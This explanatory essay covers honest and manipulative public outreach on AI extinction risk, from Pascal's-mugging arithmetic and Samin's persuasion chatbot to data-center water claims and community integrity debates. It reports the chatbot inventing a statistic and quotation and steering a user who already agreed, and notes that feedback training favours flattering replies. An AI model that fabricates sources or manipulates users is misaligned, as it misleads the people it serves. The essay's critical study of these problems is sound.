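A message for millions of people has to be much shorter than a policy paper, and people will repeat it in their own words. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, guessed that mass outreach about AI would do more harm than good. He thought the case for it relied on hoping that a "mass delusion of incorrect beliefs" would make AI seem risky and slow its development. He considered it wishful thinking to expect the public to end up with more accurate beliefs.

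A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed that most outreach could go wrong this way, but thought that one honest argument was simple enough to work. The argument is that AI companies are trying to build something smarter than humans, and leading experts disagree about whether this is safe. If we stop unnecessarily, we lose some time, but if we wrongly continue, everyone could die. The writer concluded that it is reasonable to stop until someone understands the situation better. The writer hoped this would appeal to people who don't vote because they feel uninformed, but had no data on them and asked for a study. The writer also warned that people tend to anchor on the first version of an argument they hear, so speakers should say that the conclusion doesn't depend on any minor detail.

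One objection is that this resembles Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens a harm so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing it over. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how much a halt would reduce the risk of extinction. A halt is worthwhile if that reduction, multiplied by how bad extinction would be, is greater than how bad the halt would be. Suppose extinction would be 1,000 times as bad as a halt. Lowering the risk from 20% to 10% would then do 100 times as much good as the halt does harm, while lowering it by one in a million would do only a thousandth as much.

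Now suppose the speaker counts everyone who might ever live, and says that extinction would be a trillion times as bad as a halt. Lowering the risk by one in a billion would then do 1,000 times as much good as the halt does harm, so it would hardly matter what the experts think. This version of the argument is a symmetric weapon, because someone could use an equally remote story to argue the opposite, for example that a halt would leave humanity without the AI it needs to survive a future plague. The version based on a 10-point reduction in risk isn't Pascal's mugging, though it still needs evidence for the 10 points.

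The short message doesn't include any of these numbers. "Experts disagree" could describe an even split or one dissenter in a thousand. Scientists also disagree about whether broadcasting signals to aliens could end in disaster. A speaker who doesn't think that disagreement justifies banning the broadcasts needs to explain why AI is different. She can do this by adding roughly how many experts are worried, how likely they think extinction is, and what people would lose under a halt. If she thinks extinction is almost certain, she should say that too, because her listener would otherwise assume she is unsure.

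These additions make the script fairer, but they don't address Shah's prediction about what people would believe afterward. The policy organization that uses the social media test also explains its case to volunteers, finds out what confuses them and changes the explanation. An advocate could ask volunteers a week later to repeat the argument in their own words, and revise the script if most of them describe robots that hate humans.

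### A chatbot that argues for AI risk

In *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (2025), Mikhail Samin announced a chatbot that tailors its explanation to each user. "X-risk-pilling" is slang for convincing someone of an existential risk. Samin had talked about AI with everyone from Uber drivers to MPs' staff, and noticed that people's questions usually showed what information they were missing. The chatbot asks users for their age, profession, and questions or counterarguments before it replies. Samin considered about a third of its replies basically perfect.

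The chatbot also asked users how helpful it had been, on a scale that ended with "Completely changed my mind". The first 24 ratings had a median of 5 and an average of 4.46, apparently out of 10. One zero came from someone who was already convinced, and removing it raises the average to about 4.65. Samin later reported a noticeably higher average among people who came through advertisements, but he worried that people who leave ratings may not be typical users. A helpfulness rating also doesn't measure whether someone's beliefs changed.

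In the LessWrong discussion of *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, a commenter suggested asking people, before and after they talk to the chatbot, to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. The commenter's group had used this question with articles and videos, and typically found that 30% to 65% of people added AI to their list or moved it higher. Samin liked the idea. The question would measure how persuasive the chatbot is, but not whether it persuades fairly.

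Some users thought it didn't. The chatbot gave one commenter, titotal, a 69% figure and a quotation that weren't in the paper it cited, along with broken links. Titotal called it a "lying propaganda bot". Samin answered that a notice on the page warned about invented links, that such errors were rare, and that the chatbot had said in the same conversation that surveys don't show overwhelming expert agreement. That makes deliberate deception unlikely, but a user who believed the 69% figure would still have been misled.

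Another user told the chatbot that humanity was playing Russian roulette with five chambers loaded, not six, and that this was still a very dumb idea and should stop. The chatbot kept trying to convince the user that all six were loaded, even though the user already wanted to stop. That looks more like controlling a conclusion than informing someone. Samin also said that his team was slightly more interested in what convinces people than in what they are curious about. But he rejected a suggestion to greet visitors with "I care about your opinion, please share", partly because it would be misleading. Users know that the site wants to change their minds, so they have less reason to feel cheated than the people on r/changemyview did.

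The argument about symmetry began when Ian Turner asked whether the method depended on being right, or whether someone could also use it to automate persuasion about the dangers of vaccines. Samin said it did depend on being right, because the chatbot made valid arguments. But he worried that someone could change the prompt (the chatbot's written instructions) to make it argue for anything, so he shared it only with a few organizations he trusted. A critic replied that if he feared the tool might be symmetric, he probably shouldn't have built it.

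Someone else objected that Alexander had been writing about rhetorical techniques, and that a tool is symmetric only if it is as useful for false claims as for true ones. If it were enough that people could use a tool for false claims, they argued, the rule would condemn almost every useful tool, including the printing press. The critic replied that a small change could make the chatbot symmetric. In the comments on *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, a member of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, had also applied the idea to tools, but asked whether a technique helps more when the goal is good.

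Both sides have a point, because the chatbot's conversations could be fair even if its software is easy to misuse. Keeping the prompt private does little to prevent misuse, since opponents with more money can write their own. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the instructions put accuracy first. The chatbot could also become less fair without anyone intending it. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an earlier post, points out that training a system on users' feedback tends to produce one that tells people what they want to hear. If Samin's team keeps whichever replies get the most "Completely changed my mind" ratings, it will be selecting for persuasion, and the replies will stay accurate only if the team checks accuracy separately.

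Researchers could answer Turner's question with an experiment. They could have the same chatbot discuss obscure factual questions with known answers, arguing for the true answer with half of the participants and a false one with the rest, and tell everyone the truth afterward. The chatbot's success in arguing for AI risk would count as evidence only if it was more persuasive when arguing for the true answers. Even then, the result might not carry over to AI risk, which is harder for a user to check than a fact in an encyclopedia.

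## Deciding whether a good cause justifies an exception

An advocate may find that her message fails these tests and still want to send it. A misleading leaflet seems a minor wrong if it makes AI less likely to kill everyone. People made this argument to Yudkowsky before LessWrong existed, and members still disagree about how to answer it.

### The case for an exception

Ben Albahari complained in *Great Product. Lousy Marketing* that LessWrong's members are reluctant to sell their product, which is truth. He quoted Robin Hanson's advice to choose topics on which the world will listen to you. A correct warning about AI protects nobody if no legislator hears it, so an advocate who sticks to fair methods and fails has arguably put her scruples ahead of other people's lives.

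Albahari also thought that if you don't exploit an audience's biases, someone else will. He compared members who refuse to use the Dark Arts to a pacifist who wants to end violence by disarming the police, and he suspected that they condemned the Dark Arts because they weren't good at them. He predicted that if someone wrote the most convincing paragraph ever, one that turned suicide bombers into diplomats, LessWrong members would respond by listing its fallacies.

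The police comparison supports less than Albahari wanted. Police officers carry weapons openly, under rules, and have to explain themselves when they shoot someone. A manipulative leaflet usually works only while its readers don't notice the manipulation, so nobody can review it. Albahari also quoted a narrower exception from Yudkowsky, who had conceded with regret that an honest speaker may need to match the eloquence of an opponent who has already confused the issue, "no more, no less". This exception allows eloquence but not falsehood, and it is hard to apply because each side tends to think the other started it.

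Some of what Albahari defended needs no exception. A man in a bar once told him that atomic bombs are especially terrible because radiation destroys souls. Albahari didn't correct him, but replied that a bomb kills whole communities at once and so erases the memory of who the dead were. Hanson agreed that you needn't challenge every mistake you hear. Likewise, an advocate can let a legislator's joke about the Terminator pass, as long as she doesn't leave him thinking that her case rests on it.

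Another LessWrong member later objected to the forum's attachment to honesty in general, arguing that speech, like any other action, is right or wrong only because of its consequences. On this view, a traveler who hides some gold in his sock may tell bandits that he has given them everything, and then donate what he saved. The member added that you can want true beliefs without promising to speak truthfully, since readers can check each step of an argument without trusting whoever wrote it. That reasoning works for a philosophical essay, but much less well when a legislator hears that a model deceived its testers, because he can't repeat the test and has to take the advocate's word for it.

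The same member asked people who value truth for its own sake to say how bad one lie is. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that about $5,000 can save a life. If a lie is less bad than losing a five-thousandth of a life, you should be happy to tell one for a dollar and donate the dollar. If it is worse than that, the lies of an average person, who tells more than 5,000, do more harm than a death. The member found both answers absurd. But the puzzle depends on all lies being equally bad, and praising an ugly sweater does far less damage than giving a parliament an invented date for the arrival of dangerous AI.

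Hardly anyone in these discussions defended honesty without exceptions. When a reader asked about people who hid Jews from the Nazis, Yudkowsky agreed that this was a case for lying. The question is whether warning people about AI is similar enough to justify lying too. Someone hiding Jews lies to a murderer to prevent certain and immediate harm, and the lie has to work only once. An AI advocate would be lying to people who have done nothing wrong and whose cooperation she will need for years, about a danger whose size experts dispute.

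### What the manipulator risks

The people who advised Yudkowsky to lie suggested that he say the Singularity would definitely come sooner than he thought, tell Christians that AI would create their Heaven, or tell the US government that AI would give it dominance forever. He answered them in an essay of October 19, 2008, which members later reread in *Seq Rerun Protected From Myself*. He wrote that they "do not appear to be expert liars", since most of them saw nothing odd about proposing this on public mailing lists that Google indexed.

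A member later quoted that line in a discussion about frightening the public. Someone there had imagined a stage show in which a robot nails a human accomplice to a cross. A participant who didn't want to rule out the Dark Arts replied that the show wouldn't be a direct lie, and that the people it persuaded most wouldn't be clever enough to look things up.

Yudkowsky's remark is funny, but it applies only to people who ask for permission. A skilled liar wouldn't have written to a public mailing list, so Yudkowsky would have heard mostly from unskilled ones. He acknowledged that someone could become very good at lying with practice. His more serious point was that people get good at whatever they practice, and that explaining the truth about AI is hard enough to need that practice.

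People can discover even skilled manipulation and withdraw their support. Suppose an honest message persuades 30 people in 100 and a manipulative one persuades 50. If everyone who discovers the manipulation changes their mind back, the manipulative message still keeps more supporters as long as fewer than 40% of those it persuaded find out. But discovery also hurts honest colleagues. If each person who finds out also puts off one other supporter, the limit falls to 20%. A journalist who exposes a false claim can bring the share who know past either limit in a day.

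The people an advocate most wants to keep may be the first to discover a deception. A LessWrong member pointed out that someone tricked into studying rationality will probably notice the trick once he has learned some, and may decide that rationality is a game for manipulators. Similarly, someone who starts reading about AI because a false statistic alarmed him is more likely than most people to come across the correction. One critic of the dissenting post argued that because AI risk already sounds like science fiction, a reputation for lying would hurt its advocates more than it would hurt people with an easier message. The critic also asked whether members had forgotten Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX.

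Researchers could measure this loss by showing one group a candid warning about AI and another group a manipulative one, then telling the second group how it had been manipulated. They would then give both groups a new, accurate warning from the same organization and compare how many people in each group believed it. A study that stopped after the first warning would measure the benefit of manipulation but miss most of the loss.

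Support won by manipulation may not last, even if nobody discovers the manipulation. In the comments on *Great Product. Lousy Marketing*, a member called ata argued that someone who gains better ideas but keeps the same biases can lose those ideas to the next manipulator. Albahari replied that this person is still better off than he was with only bad ideas. Ata thought the comparison left out the option of teaching him to judge evidence. Arguing that each day in Genesis was an age might persuade a Christian to accept evolution, but it wouldn't make him better at assessing other claims.

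Which of them is right depends on how long the support has to last. A manipulated legislator's vote counts as much as anyone else's if the bill comes up tomorrow and nobody can repeal it. But most AI laws need funding, enforcement and amendments for years, which gives AI companies time to win the legislator over with an emotional film of their own.

The benefit may also be smaller than it looks. Another commenter said that marketers advise selling only to people who already want the product, because manipulation rarely convinces people of things they don't already want to believe. If so, manipulation will mostly win over people who already dislike AI, and will do little to persuade an official who finds the idea of extinction absurd.

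A manipulator also loses a check on her own mistakes. Hanson told Albahari that his attitude required "a strong presumption of your own superiority", since someone who treats persuasion as war stops learning from the other side. Manipulation is also a symmetric weapon, meaning that it works as well for false claims as for true ones, so the agreement she wins is no evidence that she is right.

Yudkowsky once believed that a superintelligence would do what was right, if there was any such thing as right, and he was in a hurry to start writing its code. He said so openly, along with his doubts about morality and about how long the project would take. When he realized that it needed much more basic research, he could tell his supporters why he had changed his mind. If he had skillfully manipulated people instead, he might have got more of them to rush into a plan that he later considered badly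 mistaken.

He also asked Albahari to consider someone who thinks the Singularity is nonsense and tries to rescue its believers by posting a faked photograph of Yudkowsky committing a murder. He asked what the moral difference was, besides "they're wrong and we're right." Two members answered that this is quite a big difference, and a third said that faking evidence of murder is worse than almost any other lie. So another member offered a milder case, in which someone who is sure that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) can't work manipulates people into canceling their arrangements. If cryonics does work, he has killed them while believing he did only good.

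Being right matters, but everyone who considers an exception thinks they are right. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer and thinks any delay will kill millions can excuse their own propaganda in the same way. Phil Goetz doubted that members could use the Dark Arts only "sometimes", for instance in the run-up to the Singularity. He expected disagreements to become more complicated and the stakes to rise, so there would always be a reason to continue.

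### False claims about data centers and water

Many people who oppose AI data centers believe that the centers use enormous amounts of local water. Andy Masley, who writes about AI's environmental effects, thinks many claims about this water use are false, such as the idea that every question to a chatbot uses a bottle of water. He describes an influential headline that linked a data center to taps running dry. The story was about the data center's construction, but a reader in a hurry would think that running the data center had used up the water. Masley also worries about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, so people ask him why he doesn't go along with the false claims, since they make data centers unpopular and AI companies need data centers.

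Masley replied in 2026 that the backlash probably wouldn't slow AI much. When one county refuses a data center, others usually compete for it. Companies train their most advanced models at perhaps a dozen sites, and as far as he knows no local campaign has blocked any of them. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if nobody built the blocked data centers anywhere else.

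A delay of ten hours can still look worthwhile to someone who thinks the stakes are high enough. Suppose that delaying AI by a year would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. A ten-hour delay would then lower it by about one in 88,000. With eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving about 91,000 lives, which seems to justify almost any lie about water.

But the lie could also do harm on the same scale. Suppose that a trusted movement could eventually win a treaty that lowered the chance of extinction by ten percentage points. If the lie made that treaty less likely by more than about one in 8,800, it would cause more deaths than it prevented. Nobody can estimate an effect that small, so the answer depends on which effects the advocate remembers to include. An advocate who counts the ten hours but leaves out the treaty is making the mistake that critics call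 naive consequentialism, which means choosing each act by its expected results while underrating indirect harms and your own errors.

Masley says he could be "really wrong" if the backlash led to a national moratorium along with strict export controls to stop China from catching up, which he thinks might be good policy. If fifty similar states each imposed a ban and the delays added up, the total would be only 10 to 21 days. A national ban could cause a longer delay, because it could also stop new training sites and would leave companies nowhere in the country to move to. An advocate who thought the water claims would bring about such a ban would have a much stronger argument for using them. But she would also be basing a major national policy on a claim that opponents could disprove and would be motivated to challenge.

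Masley's argument about trust doesn't depend on how long the delay is. People who warn about AI already ask the public to accept an extraordinary claim, and listeners know that people with extreme beliefs sometimes use them as an excuse to break ordinary rules. If advocates lie about something as simple as water, he argues, listeners can reasonably conclude that the advocates are using their views on extinction as such an excuse, or have stopped listening to criticism. He would like AI safety to be a place where people "won't abjectly bullshit you".

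He also thinks the arguments a movement uses affect who joins it. Working on AI safety means making judgments with very little certainty, and bad statistics will attract people who don't check statistics. He doesn't want advocates to recruit with claims they know are false, but he also doesn't want to shun anyone who once believed the water claims, since everyone believes something silly at some point.

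The water claims could also do more direct damage. Masley finds that people who consider a chatbot wasteful often refuse to believe that it can do anything impressive, which makes it harder to convince them that later systems might be dangerous. If voters come to see banning data centers as the toughest position on AI, a politician can take credit for a ban and leave the models unregulated. Both effects are plausible, though Masley calls this part of his thinking speculative.

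The weakest part of Masley's case is the claim that audiences reward honesty. One of his readers pointed out that people make up stories about effective altruists despite the movement's care with facts, and found it hard to argue that public debate rewards that care. The reader trusted the movement more because of its care, but someone who reads and comments on a long essay about honesty isn't a typical voter. Masley's point about who joins is less vulnerable to this objection, because a movement can benefit from attracting careful people even if most voters never notice how careful it is.

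### Allies over real harms

An advocate who wants more public support can look for people whose complaints about AI are true. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in spring 2026, describes a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thinks that larger protests will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. He calls all four issues symptoms of the same problem, a small group of investors and executives with great and unrestrained power. Transformer cites a Seismic poll in which extinction risk ranked last among public concerns about AI in every demographic group.

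The writer Anton Leicht objects that a movement taking up everyone's complaints will end up dropping extinction risk. Demands that attract crowds, such as data center moratoriums, don't necessarily make good policy, and he thinks AI safety could lose its reputation for expertise if a popular movement is badly run. McCoy answers that Congress will pass some AI legislation anyway, and that whoever organizes will shape it.

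Leicht's objection is about strategy, and an alliance could fail in the way he fears even if nobody is deceived. Advocates would be dishonest if they pretended to care about jobs or hid from their allies what worries them most. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public, says openly that this risk is his main concern and that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". A parents' group that knows this can decide whether to work with him.

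Data centers can be one of these side roads. Masley sees the backlash as a chance to talk to people who are newly interested in AI, and suggests treating them like intelligent friends who are wrong about one question. An advocate at a town meeting could say that the water figures on the leaflet are mistaken, that residents are still entitled to know what the building will cost them, and that she came because of the AI that companies might train in buildings like it. She may lose some of the audience, but the rest will have heard her correct a claim that would have helped her, which gives them some reason to believe her about the danger of AI.

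### Whether advocates keep the norm

Masley says that no AI safety group he knows of uses the false water claims, and that nobody senior in the field has asked him to stop correcting them. But when a LessWrong member wrote in November 2025 that he would be proud of the AI safety community as long as it kept its high standards of integrity and honor, Oliver Habryka replied that the community didn't have particularly much of either.

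Someone then asked Habryka to compare the AI safety community with nine other groups. He answered that people should be more on guard against deception from AI safety than from seven of them, including political parties, religions, university departments and large corporations. The other two, AI companies and the US military, called for more caution than AI safety, and he later said that the American political right did too. He explained that people in AI safety are unusually capable and determined, and that many of them accept something like naive consequentialism. He thought that religions and parties may make more false statements but put much less effort into planning what any one person will believe.

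One member called this a wild claim and said that in ten years around the community he had never seen people make such plans. His own organization, which tests its explanations on volunteers, did plan its messages, but he said it was strict about stating its real beliefs and uncertainties. Habryka thought many others planned in the same way without being strict about this, and he named FTX and Leverage, a research group with ties to the community. The member replied that these were extreme cases and didn't show that planned deception was routine. Habryka agreed that he hadn't shown his examples were typical.

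They were partly talking about different people. Habryka estimated that about half of the AI safety community works for AI companies, and he suspected the other member of leaving those people out. Another participant thought self-deception was more common than deliberate lying, because people stop questioning a claim once they notice it is useful. Habryka agreed that this happens a lot, but he thought it was at least as common elsewhere and that this community stood out for planned deception.

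All of this is testimony from people with different acquaintances, and none of them counted cases. Ten years without seeing a deceptive plan is weak evidence that there are none, since people who make such plans don't tell strict colleagues about them. Masley's claim is easier to check, because a false statistic about water can't influence the public unless someone publishes it, and anyone can read what AI safety groups have published. Checking Habryka's claim would require private messages like the ones that came out after FTX collapsed.
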